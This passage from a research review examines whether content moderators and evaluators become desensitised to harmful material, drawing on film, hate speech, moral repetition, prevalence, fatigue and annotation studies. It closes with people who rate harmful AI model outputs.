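The link between feeling and judgement may also be weaker than psychologists once thought. *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas* (Horne and Powell, 2016) found that moral dilemmas caused strong emotions, but these were only weakly correlated with what people decided. Dilemmas are an odd test, though, because someone who must choose between killing one person and letting five die has reasons to feel terrible about both options, so her distress doesn't favour either. A video of a beating presents no such conflict, so feelings might have more influence on how people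 judge it.

Some well-known findings in this field have not held up. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that prompting people to think about cleanliness made their moral judgements milder. Johnson and colleagues repeated the work in 2014 with much larger samples and did not find the effect. That failure counts against the idea that any passing feeling can sway a moral judgement, but it counts less against the first step of the argument here, which concerns feelings about the thing a person is judging.

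### Violent films and the victim in a mock trial

The experiments most often cited as evidence of desensitisation began in the 1980s with feature films. In *The Effects of Multiple Exposures to Filmed Violence Against Women* (Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod, 1984), men watched five films that depicted violence against women. By the end, they reacted less negatively to the films and rated them as less violent and less degrading to women. They then watched a mock rape trial and judged the woman's injuries to be less severe than men who had not seen the films did.

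The same researchers published a better controlled version in 1988. In *Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Violent and Sexually Degrading Depictions of Women*, men watched either two or five films of one type: violent "slasher" films, non-violent pornography, or teenage sex comedies. After each film, they reported their feelings and their view of it. According to *Film and desensitization*, the men who watched five films saw them over two weeks, then evaluated the victim in a videotaped sexual assault trial for what they thought was an unrelated study. A control group who had seen no films also watched the trial.

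The men who saw slasher films became less anxious and less depressed by them. They were also less sympathetic to the woman in the trial, and had less empathy for rape victims in general, but the drop in empathy appeared only after the longer series. Neither of the other two types of film changed how men judged the trial, so watching films for hours or seeing sexual ones cannot explain the result.

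The message of the films is harder to rule out. A slasher film shows women being hurt for entertainment, and men might pick up an attitude from it that lowers their sympathy for a victim, even if their distress stays as strong as ever. A series of five films mixes this influence with the effect of repetition, but experiments with one film can help to separate the two. Weisz and Earls (1995), in *Effects of Exposure to Filmed Sexual Violence on Attitudes Toward Rape*, randomly assigned 193 students to one of four films and measured their attitudes afterwards. Any difference between groups in such a design comes from what the films contained.

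The slasher experiments show that the men's feelings weakened and that the same men came to view a victim less sympathetically, but they leave some doubt about whether the first change caused the second. If the material's message directly reduces sympathy for victims, a moderator who reads hundreds of posts mocking abuse victims is at risk even if the posts still upset her, and a course that kept her from becoming numb would not protect her.

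In 1995, Charles Mullin and Daniel Linz also tested whether people recover. Their participants, too, reacted less and rated the films as less sexually violent as the series went on. Three days after the last film, they had less sympathy for victims of domestic violence than people who had seen no films, and rated the victims' injuries as less severe. Five days after the last film, the difference had disappeared.

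The recovery is encouraging, but moderators rarely get five days away from the material. If they recovered at the same rate, which is a large assumption, a week's holiday would be long enough but a normal weekend would not. They also have years of exposure, so recovery after a handful of films is weak evidence of how they would recover.

Judging how severe an injury is comes closer to an evaluator's task than feeling sympathy does. A juror who feels little for a victim can still follow the judge's instructions, but one who underrates the injury has misjudged part of the case. Participants underrated injuries in both the 1984 and 1995 studies. In both, they had watched fictional films and then judged what looked like real cases, and in 1995 the films showed sexual violence while the cases involved domestic violence. The change in judgement therefore seems to have spread beyond the films themselves.

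### Parents who set age limits

Deciding which films suit children resembles content review, since parents watch a clip and judge whether it is acceptable. Romer and colleagues (2014), in *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, showed 1,000 American parents three pairs of short scenes with violent or sexual content, in random order. After each one, the parents gave the minimum age they considered suitable for the film.

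*Parents become less sensitive to movie violence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2014) reports that parents at first set the minimum age for watching the scenes at about 17, but by the sixth scene the average had fallen to 13.9 for violence and 14 for sex. They also grew more willing to let their own children watch. The scenes were shown in random order, so the later ones were not milder on average.

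A fall of three years is far larger than anything the other experiments in this area produced, and it happened within one short online survey. That speed is a reason to doubt that desensitisation explains all of it. A parent who answers "17" for the first clip has nothing to compare it with. By the fourth, she can compare it with the earlier clips and may decide that it is not so bad. Her answers would then fall even if every clip upset her equally.

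Some findings fit a general loosening of standards better than numbness to one kind of content. Freedman reports in *Does repeated media exposure desensitize parents to violence and sex* that parents relaxed about sexual scenes whether these came first or late in the sequence, after violent ones. Older parents relaxed less than younger ones. Parents who had watched more films in the past week were more lenient about the clips, which could mean that films had dulled them or that relaxed people watch more films.

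The researchers inferred the loss of feeling from the age limits parents reported. A later experiment, reported in *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson, 2018), measured feelings too. PG-13 is the American rating for films that may be unsuitable for children under 13. In the experiment, 610 parents watched four 90-second clips of gun violence from popular films. They were randomly assigned to see violence that the story made seem justified or violence that it did not. The researchers removed the graphic consequences, as PG-13 films tend to do, and asked parents about their emotional reactions, whether the violence was justified, and the minimum age for viewing.

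This time the parents did not become emotionally desensitised, but they were still more permissive when the gun violence seemed justified. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that they considered justified violence suitable from age 15 and unjustified violence from age 16. A change in severity ratings is therefore poor evidence of a change in feeling, since the perceived reasons for an act can change the ratings without any numbing.

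Changes in evaluators' judgements are ambiguous in the same way. A moderator who becomes more lenient about videos of shootings may be desensitised, or she may have learned to recognise the self-defence and news footage that her platform's policy allows.

Healio's *Parents susceptible to violence, sex desensitization in movies* (2014) reports a suggestion that something similar has happened to professional film raters. The experiment did not test this, because its 1,000 participants were all parents. Film raters would be a good group to study, since they apply a standard to disturbing material every week and their decisions are public.

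### Reading about the same misdeed again

Newer research avoids most of the complications of film by using short written descriptions. Its main finding, which the psychologist Daniel Effron calls the moral repetition effect, is that people judge a misdeed less harshly if they have read the same description before. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, including city residents of 55 nationalities and people online. Participants rated wrongs ranging from business misconduct to everyday bad behaviour, and they judged those they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment.

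Those experiments took minutes. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect survives in daily life. It worked like this:

1. For 15 days, participants received five headlines a day by text message, one every two hours. To earn money they replied with a rating of how interesting each headline was.
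2. Eight of the headlines described invented corporate wrongs, such as an airline attendant slapping a crying baby. Each participant saw two of the eight 16 times in all, two eight times, two four times and two twice, counting the final survey.
3. On day 16, participants rated these eight and eight new ones from 0 to 100 for how unethical the behaviour was, how angry it made them and how unusual it seemed. They also rated how true each headline was.

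Different participants saw different headlines repeated, so the repeated wrongs were no milder than the new ones. The 607 people who finished rated the repeated wrongs 79.40 for unethicality on average, and the new ones 80.85. Only three of them guessed that the study was about exposure and moral judgement.

The difference is real but very small. It was about half the size of the effect in comparable laboratory experiments, and people who read about the slapped baby for the sixteenth time still think the slap was wrong. Each further repetition also had less effect. Pillai and colleagues found that ratings fell by 0.80 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views. Going from one view to 16 therefore lowers ratings by about 2.2 points, since ln 16 is 2.77. If the curve held up to 1,000 views, which no one has tested, the total drop would be only about 5.5 points.

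If this pattern holds, a new recruit would change most in the first days of seeing a given item, and an experienced moderator would hardly change. That would fit accounts from police and moderators who described going numb within weeks or months, although they were describing their feelings, not the labels they gave.

#### Whether anger explains the fall

Pillai and colleagues also tested whether reduced anger could explain the lower ratings. Repetition lowered anger by 2.08 points, and each one-point drop in anger was associated with a 0.47-point drop in rated unethicality. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect explained by anger, which they put at 0.97 points, or roughly two thirds of the total. Seeing the wrongs as less unusual explained another 0.25 points, which left little of the effect unexplained.

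This kind of calculation, called mediation analysis, cannot prove that anger came first. Participants gave all their ratings in one survey, and a person who has decided that an act is less serious may report less anger as a result. Effron's laboratory work provides a stronger test because he intervened, telling people to base their judgements on reason and not on emotion. With this instruction, the moral repetition effect disappeared, as expected if it depends on feelings, though the instruction may also have made people think harder in general.

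#### When many people have condemned it

Repetition can also make an act seem worse. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, point out that readers may infer that a story is infamous if it keeps turning up from different sources. In their five experiments with 3,939 people, each repetition came from a different news outlet or individual. Repetition dulled people's feelings, which reduced condemnation, but it also suggested infamy, which increased it. In most comparisons, the dulling had the larger effect. When the researchers displayed over a million negative reactions beside each repeated story, repetition still dulled feelings but no longer lowered condemnation.

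The table compares the size of the effect in several experiments. The second and third rows come from the online supplement to Brady and Effron's paper, which also gives the figure in the first row, calculated from two of Effron's earlier experiments.

| How people met the wrongdoing again | Participants | Fall in unethicality rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical headline, minutes apart | 1,261 | 3.11 |
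| Shared by different social media users | 807 | 3.09 |
| Reported by different news outlets | 1,003 | 1.87 |
| Text messages over 15 days | 607 | 1.43 |

In the result with over a million reactions, participants felt less but condemned just as much, which makes it hard to infer feelings from labels. A moderator whose queue shows how many users have reported a post might also feel less but judge it just as harshly, because she can see from the count that others find it serious.

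#### Numb to the item or to the kind

All of these experiments compared wrongs that people had already read about with new wrongs of the same type. This comparison is a good way to measure habituation to a particular story, but it can't reliably detect desensitisation to a whole class of wrongs. If two weeks of headlines about corporate scandals had made participants care less about corporate scandals in general, their ratings of the new headlines would have fallen too, and the comparison would not have revealed the change. To detect it, researchers would need a group who received harmless texts for two weeks.

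Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to extend to different descriptions of the same wrong, and Brady and Effron's results with different outlets support this. But except for re-uploaded clips, a moderator sees thousands of different victims and acts. An effect tied to one story might not change her judgements at all, while an effect on a whole class of wrongs might be larger than the few points in the table, and these experiments don't show which would apply to her.

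If people rate an item as milder simply because they have seen it before, an evaluator's ratings of anchor items will fall even if her judgement of new material has not changed. Employers who use anchor items can avoid this by having a panel match several sets of items for severity, then giving each evaluator a set she has not seen.

Small shifts in ratings can still matter near the line between "keep" and "remove". In an invented example, an evaluator flags 90 of 100 harmful items and 10 of 100 harmless ones. All the items then come to seem 0.12 standard deviations milder to her, but she keeps the same cut-off. The criterion c rises from 0 to 0.12, so she now flags about 88 harmful items and 8 harmless ones. She makes almost the same number of errors, but two more of them are misses. On a platform that reviews millions of posts, two more misses per hundred harmful items would mean many more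 missed posts, most of them borderline.

### Hate speech and what "sensitivity" means

Much of what moderators read is hostile text, so a Polish study of hate speech is especially relevant. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski, 2018) combined two national surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, with an experiment on 76.

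In the surveys, people who often came across hate speech were less sensitive to it, and people who were less sensitive were more prejudiced against the groups it attacked. In a mediation analysis, lower sensitivity accounted for part of the link between exposure and prejudice. The surveys cannot establish the order of events, since prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common. In the experiment, the researchers controlled the exposure, so the order was known. Participants repeatedly exposed to hate speech were less sensitive to it afterwards, and more prejudiced, than a control group.

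"Sensitivity" here mainly meant how offensive people found hateful statements, which is a judgement about the statements and close to a severity rating. The study is therefore good evidence that exposure can lower such ratings, at least for a while and in a small sample. It is weaker evidence that fading emotions were the reason, because a person may also call a slur less offensive after coming to share the view behind it. One reader of hostile comments in the Korean experiment seemed to be starting to adopt the commenters' views.

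Prejudice would be a worse problem for a company than numbness because it could be harder to detect. A numb moderator might become a little more lenient about everything, which an audit could detect. But a moderator who came to share the hostility in the content she reviewed might become lenient about attacks on one group while staying strict about attacks on others, so her overall figures would barely change.

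### A violent game that left empathy intact

There is also evidence against the second step of the argument, that repetition weakens feelings. In the surveys described earlier, the moderators exposed most often were the most distressed, and the parents who watched gun violence in 2018 did not report going numb. An experiment with video games also provides evidence against this step.

In 2023, Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues published a study of 89 men who had not played violent games before. The men played either a highly violent game or a non-violent version of it over two weeks. Before and after, the researchers measured responses to another person's pain and to images of real violence while the men lay in a brain scanner. The violent game did not reduce their empathy or their reactions to the images. The statistical method could distinguish a lack of effect from a lack of data, and the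 results favoured no effect.

The design is stronger than that of the older film experiments because it measured the same people before any exposure and used two versions of the game that differed mainly in violence. It also measured brain activity in addition to collecting self-reports. The result makes it doubtful that a couple of weeks of fictional violence desensitises people to real violence.

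The experiment is weaker evidence about reviewers, who look at real injuries for years. The men in it knew that nobody was getting hurt, and had no reason to carry a response from the game over to a real person. Lengersdorff and colleagues also measured feelings, not moral judgements, so the study bears on the second step but not the third. It does give employers a modest reason not to count on violent games or fictional clips to toughen recruits before they see real material.

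The game experiment may conflict less with the slasher film findings than it seems to. The men in the 1980s mostly became less upset by slasher films, the same kind of material they had been watching. The game experiment makes their lower sympathy for the victim in the trial harder to believe, but even there, the trial presented the same kind of victim as the films. A game in which the player attacks strangers doesn't match a scene of someone in pain that closely.

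### When the judge has a rulebook

None of these participants had to apply a detailed policy. They judged how unethical an act seemed, how badly a woman was hurt or how old a child should be, and most of these questions had no wrong answer. Evaluators, by contrast, can give wrong answers, and someone may check their work.

Effron's finding about reason is the best available hint that rules would help. If telling people to set emotion aside for a few minutes removes the effect, a written standard that never mentions emotion might too. But the instruction differed from a rulebook because participants could still decide for themselves what reason required. They had also just been given the instruction, whereas a moderator in her second year may know the policy by heart and still go by how a post feels when she has 15 seconds to decide.

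Other experiments suggest that reflection changes what people attend to. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three in which people became more sensitive to moral norms when they thought about their reasons, but not when they thought about their intuitions. These were general norms, such as the norm against causing harm, not clauses in a policy. Reflection affected how much weight people gave to consequences in only one of the three experiments.

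Accountability alone may not be enough. In a supplementary experiment in Brady and Effron's paper, half of the participants were asked to imagine that friends and strangers would see their ratings on social media. The researchers expected this to shrink the moral repetition effect, but the effect was 3.92 points in this group and 2.25 among those who expected privacy, a difference that could be due to chance. Imagining an audience is a much weaker form of accountability than being checked by an auditor with a list of correct answers, but the result does not support the idea that people correct for numbness as soon as others are watching.

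How much protection a rule gives probably depends on its wording. Consider two invented rules:

- Remove images in which a dead person's face is visible.
- Remove images that are gratuitously gruesome.

An evaluator can apply a rule about visible faces without feeling anything, because she only has to look for a face. A rule against gratuitous gore requires her to decide what is gruesome and how much of it is gratuitous, and she may have little to go on except her own reaction. If that reaction has faded, her threshold will shift even though she sincerely believes she is following the policy. Most real policies contain both kinds of language. Numbness should therefore affect judgements first under clauses with words like "degrading", "severe" or "graphic", and hardly at all under clauses that list visible features.

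Existing methods could easily test that prediction. Researchers could show half of a group disturbing posts for two weeks and the other half ordinary ones, then have everyone label the same new, borderline items. Within each half, some people would give their own opinion, some would apply a rule about visible features, and some would apply a rule with evaluative words. If the exposed group were more lenient only when giving opinions, the fourth step of the argument would fail. If it were just as lenient when applying the rule about visible features, employers would have much more reason to worry.

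The researchers would also have to ask how each item made people feel. They would have to record severity ratings separately from decisions, because the two did not change together in the Korean experiment with softened hate speech.

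## Other reasons an evaluator's labels shift over time

A moderator who flags fewer posts than she did last year may have become desensitised. But her labels can also change while her feelings about the material stay the same. Her queue may contain fewer harmful posts, she may be tired, the company may have redesigned the form she fills in, she may have come to believe some of the claims she reads, or she may know the rules better.

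### When harmful items become rare

Psychologists have found that a low prevalence, meaning a small share of harmful items in the queue, can push judgements in two opposite directions.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people sorted items into two kinds while one kind gradually became rarer. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call purple ones blue. They also started to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to object to harmless requests when unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned them about it, or told and paid them to resist it. If moderators behave the same way, cleaning up a platform would lead them to flag posts they used to pass.

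Research on rare targets, such as tumours in scans or weapons in luggage, usually finds the reverse, with people missing a larger share of targets when they are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe the two results as opposite shifts in the criterion, with rarity leading people to demand more evidence in the search studies and less in the experiment with dots.

#### A field experiment with blood cells

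Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested how rarity affects labelling on DiagnosUs, a working platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants decided whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous "blast" cells. The platform showed them the right answer after a third of the images. The other two thirds were the images that needed labels, and 20% of these were blasts in every group. The researchers varied only the share of blasts among the images with feedback, which was 20% for some groups and 50% for others.

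When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, participants missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts in the other images and wrongly flagged about 10 to 15% of the normal cells. Participants who saw blasts in half of their feedback images missed fewer blasts but flagged more normal cells, so their two error rates were much closer together. All participants labelled the same mix of blasts and normal cells in the other images, so the difference came from what the feedback had taught them to expect.

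The effect can be much larger. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students knew what proportion of the images were blasts. When the proportion was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts. Having several people label each image and taking the majority vote makes such errors more common, because a majority vote helps only if each voter is right more than half the time. If three people each independently miss 60% of the blasts, their majority vote will miss about 65%.

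Demanding more evidence can be reasonable, though. When most items are harmless, a doubtful one probably is too. In the standard version of signal detection theory, if a miss and a false alarm count as equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the prevalence. The midpoints of the error rates above give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4. With p at 0.2, the formula gives a c of about 0.9, so the participants were demanding less evidence than someone who only wanted to minimise errors. What makes their misses a problem is that a missed cancer cell is usually worse than a false alarm. The same is true of a missed threat on many platforms.

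Balanced feedback was one remedy. Another was to ask participants how likely it was that each image showed a blast, which reduced the misses of groups compared with yes/no answers when feedback blasts were rare. The platform can then correct these estimates. It takes a group's average estimate q and replaces it with q′, using

ln[q′/(1 − q′)] = α ln[q/(1 − q)] + β

It sets α and β so that the corrected estimates fit the images with known answers. If both equalled 1, for instance, an estimate of 35% would become 59%, and the image would count as a blast. In one set of labels, roughly three quarters of the images with average estimates between 29% and 43% were blasts, so those estimates needed a large correction.

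In the 20% condition, groups of nine who gave yes/no answers missed 28% of the blasts. Groups of nine with corrected estimates missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 3% of the normal cells. The gain came from correcting the group's average. Correcting only each person's own estimates raised individual misses to about 60%, close to the 57% that the error-minimising criterion implies. The method also needs known answers, which are harder to obtain for borderline posts than for blood cells.

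#### Why the two findings conflict

The main difference seems to be what people know about how common the targets are. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which discusses Lyu and colleagues' work, feedback after each answer can determine the direction of the effect when people don't know the prevalence in advance. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with images of skin lesions, found this pattern too. With feedback, people demanded more evidence when the targets were rare. Without it, that effect disappeared, with a slight reversal that could be due to chance.

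An evaluator who learns from feedback that most of her doubtful items were harmless becomes less likely to flag the next one. Without feedback, she has only her own answers to go by. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, suggests that people in Levari and colleagues' experiments noticed they were rarely choosing one of the answers and widened that category to compensate.

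People can also learn the prevalence without feedback. The students who missed half of the blasts got none during the main part of their experiment, but they knew that only one image in ten was a blast. The kind of question may also matter, because people have more freedom to redraw the line between unethical and acceptable requests than the line between cancerous and non-cancerous cells, which doesn't depend on who is looking.

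Moderators' work has features of both kinds of task. They have written rules and audits, but they usually don't learn right away whether a decision was right, and many borderline posts have no obvious answer. A moderator who gets a lot of feedback might become more lenient as harmful posts become rare. A moderator who gets little feedback might become more lenient after moving to a queue full of severe material, if the effect found by Levari and colleagues also works in reverse and her idea of harm narrows. Either change would look just like desensitisation. Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent these shifts. The security professionals missed rare fake documents, and there was no sign in the skin lesion experiment that expertise reduced the effect, though the measure of expertise was crude.

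Training could cause a similar confusion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes experiments in which people completed a short block with many targets and feedback, then reported targets more readily for some time after targets became rare again. A recruit who trains on a set in which half of the items are harmful might therefore start her job too strict and relax as she gets used to the real queue, and her employer might conclude that the work had desensitised her.

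An experiment could separate the effects of prevalence and exposure by giving two groups the same number of disturbing items and adding extra harmless ones to one group's queue. If only that group's criterion changed, exposure to disturbing material would not explain the change.

### Tiredness and autopilot

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students who were native Setswana speakers label 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets each.

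The three students' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Their average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was steady for two students and less consistent for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign of autopilot, in which people repeat a label without much thought.

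That may be right, but chance would also produce runs of this length. If someone labels tweets carefully in random order, and her labels have the same proportions as the final dataset (about 42% negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive), her average run will be about 1.6 tweets. If one label becomes more common in a later batch, her runs will get longer even if she is still paying attention. Comparing each student's runs with a random reshuffling of her own labels would show whether the runs were longer than expected by chance.

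The students also got faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but speed had no clear link with agreement. The largest gain in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and the steepest fall in agreement came after speed had levelled off, so speed alone would have been a poor guide to fatigue.

The best predictor of disagreement was the time between the first and last of the three students' labels on a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when that gap was a minute or less and 0.65 when it was more than a day. The gaps were longest in the later batches, when the students had deadlines and exams, so other changes by then may partly explain the lower agreement. The software did not show the students one another's labels, but those who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together and talking. High agreement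 also doesn't mean the labels were accurate, since three tired people can agree on a wrong label.

Individual lapses are easier to see when the right answers are known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined records of 2,571 online workers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. In this short and easy task, only 18 workers (0.7%) were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, while another's accuracy dropped to about 15% for a short stretch and then recovered.

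Mou and colleagues also cite evidence about radiologists, whose judgements are much harder. In a mammography study, 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. They had a higher rate of false alarms later in the morning, so fatigue, if that was the cause, doesn't necessarily make people lenient. In a separate analysis of 117,402 radiology reports, the similarity between trainees' drafts and the final versions fell as the day went on, partly recovered around midday, and recovered less towards the end of the week. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to the final report is only a rough guide to accuracy.

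Recovery after a break helps to distinguish fatigue from desensitisation, which lasts longer by definition, but not from habituation, because a habituated response can also recover with rest. To tell fatigue from habituation, researchers would need to measure how people felt about the items as well as how well they labelled them. None of this evidence concerns harmful content directly. Mou and colleagues ran an experiment with hate speech, but they used a simulated reviewer and chose how its accuracy would change.

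### A change in the form

Rearranging the questions can also shift labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five versions of a form for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. Annotators could label each tweet as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither.

Annotators labelled 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech when a single screen asked about both hate speech and offensive language. They labelled 33.5% as hate speech when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. A company that switched from two passes to a single screen could therefore get a fifth fewer hate speech labels, even if the posts and the staff's sensitivity stayed the same.

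Order also affected the labels. Annotators who judged offensive language on their first pass found it in 59.0% of the tweets, compared with 54.4% for those who judged it on their second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the later labels. People may also have learned to take shortcuts once they knew how many tweets were left.

Kern and colleagues did not treat any set of labels as correct, so we can't tell from their results whether a layout changed d′ or only the criterion. The safest way to study evaluators over time is to keep the form the same, or to test the old and new versions side by side before switching.

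### Coming to believe the claims

A moderator who reads the same false claim many times may come to find it more plausible. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. It differs from the moral repetition effect described earlier, which changes how wrong people think an act is.

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested it on moderators at TaskUs, most of them in India and the Philippines. Four of the researchers worked for the company. The first experiment, with 199 moderators, had three steps:

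1. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false.
2. They did an unrelated task.
3. They rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones.

The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a rise of 3.2 percentage points (7.1% in relative terms). On the accuracy scale, the difference was 0.10 points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15). The difference was about the same for true and false headlines, so repetition made moderators more inclined to believe claims in general without clearly making them worse at telling true from false. If their task had been to flag false claims, c would have risen and d′ would have stayed about the same.

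As a remedy, the researchers then asked people how accurate each headline was, instead of how interesting, when they first saw it. When people had first rated false headlines for interest, repetition raised the headlines' scores by 0.11 points in a survey of 997 people in India and by 0.12 points in a survey of 1,184 people in the Philippines. Asking about accuracy instead removed this effect in both countries.

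A second experiment with 239 moderators produced the same result. Repetition raised the rated accuracy of false headlines by 0.09 points among moderators who had first rated the headlines for interest, and the accuracy question reduced this effect by 0.15 points. The interval for that reduction ran from 0.02 to 0.28, so the true reduction may be much smaller than 0.15 points.

Moderators who check for misinformation may already ask themselves whether a claim is true. A moderator in a hate speech queue decides whether a post attacks a protected group, and may read a conspiracy theory fifty times without being asked if it is accurate. She may need the prompt most, although Lin and colleagues did not compare queues. Their experiments took place in a single session, so it is unclear how large the effect becomes after months of exposure or how often staff would need the prompt.

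### Getting better at the rules

A new evaluator who learns the rules may flag fewer items and make fewer mistakes. Her average severity rating can also fall, because she learns to disregard upsetting features that the policy doesn't cover.

In an invented example, a recruit rates ten posts for severity under the policy, from 1 to 5. Eight are grim news photographs from a war, which the policy allows, and two are threats in coded slang, which it bans. At first she gives each photograph a 4 and each threat a 2, for an average of 3.6. Six months later she gives each photograph a 2 and each threat a 4, for an average of 2.4. Her average has fallen by a third, but all her ratings have moved closer to the policy.

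If she had become desensitised, her ratings of the threats would probably have stayed the same or fallen as well. To tell the two changes apart, a test set needs some items that are less severe under the rules than they look and some that are more severe. A set of only gruesome but permitted images could not distinguish a moderator who had improved from one who had become desensitised.

Timing doesn't help much either. People usually improve fastest when they start a task, and the police staff and moderators described earlier remembered going numb in their first weeks or months, so a recruit may well go through both changes at once. She may also pick up her auditor's habits, so her accuracy scores could rise even if the auditor is too lenient. Checking her labels against an independent panel's would reveal this.

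### Showing the same item twice

The anchor items described earlier can include hidden repeats, which are items the evaluator has already labelled and sees again, unmarked. If she labels one differently the second time, the difference cannot come from a change in the material.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports how consistently two researchers labelled sentences in a task unrelated to harm. They read 1,000 sentences from papers on language technology and labelled each use of the phrase "rather than" as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 of the early sentences came up again later under new identifiers, so each researcher labelled 80 sentences twice. One researcher gave 61 of them the same label both times, and the other gave 67 the same label.

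People sometimes label borderline cases inconsistently, so the changed labels alone don't show drift. Drift would make most of the changes go in the same direction. For the first researcher, three labels changed to "annoying" and four changed from "annoying" to something else. For the second, two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. Most of the other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". An exact McNemar test, which checks whether the changes are more one-sided than expected by chance, found no sign of drift in either researcher (p = 1 and p = 0.5).

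But the test could have detected only a large drift. With so few changes, reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least six in one direction and none in the other. To detect a small shift, a company would need many more repeats, preferably of borderline items, where a shift would show first.

The repeats were also too close together to detect changes between batches. The second researcher found 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Because each sentence was repeated only within its own batch, the repeats could not show whether the researcher had changed or the second batch was simply more annoying. The first researcher's rate was steady across both batches but higher in a later set, and this researcher reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues consider this consistent with sensitisation.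 To find out whether a moderator's judgements have changed over a year, an employer would have to repeat items a year apart.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also accounted for prevalence, because Levari and colleagues had found that how common a category is can affect how readily people use it. They kept some phrases from 2019 papers, which were hardly ever annoying, in the second batch.

Hidden repeats are harder to use with disturbing material. A moderator may remember a beheading video a year later and give the same answer from memory, which would hide any drift. The moral repetition effect could also make the video seem milder to her. The matched sets of new items suggested earlier avoid both problems, but the matching is never perfect, so it makes sense to use repeats as well. Each repeat also exposes her to the disturbing item again. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could misuse records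 of individual accuracy to monitor workers, and a moderator who fears for her job may label defensively, which would change her criterion.

### What each cause should do to the numbers

Several causes can raise c, so a rise in c does not by itself show desensitisation. A study would also have to record how the items make evaluators feel, what share of the queue is harmful and when the rules or the form changed. In the table, "higher" c means the evaluator needs more evidence before she flags an item. An asterisk marks an inference that no study directly supports. Most of the studies measured error rates, ratings or agreement without calculating c or d′, and hardly any linked response times to a cause.

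| Cause | c | d′ | Response time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Higher* | Same or lower* | Shorter* | None that measured all three |
| Harmful items become rarer, and she gets feedback or knows the prevalence | Higher | Same* | Shorter for harmless items* | Epping and colleagues; Lyu and colleagues |
| Harmful items become rarer, without feedback | Lower | Same* | Little change* | Levari and colleagues |
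| Fatigue | Either way* | Lower* | No clear link with agreement | Abdulmumin and colleagues; Mou and colleagues |
| New form or question order | Either way* | Unpredictable* | Depends on the form* | Kern and colleagues |
| Belief in repeated claims, when the task is to flag false ones | Higher | Same | Shorter* | Lin and colleagues |
| Better command of the rules | Closer to what the policy requires* | Higher* | Shorter* | None that isolated learning |

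## What is known about people who judge harmful model outputs

The judgements of people who evaluate AI models' outputs could drift for any of these reasons, but researchers know much less about these evaluators than about moderators or police. Published research describes their tasks in some detail but contains little about how the work affects them, and even less about whether their judgements change.

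### Where people still decide

AI model testing uses the judgement of red-teamers, annotators who rate answers for harm, and specialists who check whether a technical answer would really help someone do damage. Sometimes one person does all three jobs.

A small group of annotators may each label thousands of outputs. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators rated 2,904 model responses in each of two phases, on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Seventeen people gave 47,408 ratings in the first phase, an average of about 2,800 each, and 12 people gave 34,848 in the second, an average of about 2,900 each.

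The study compared model releases over time, so a change in the annotators could look like a change in the models. If the second-phase annotators were more lenient, because they were desensitised or for another reason, the models they rated would seem safer than they were. Having them also rate some first-phase responses would help to reveal this.

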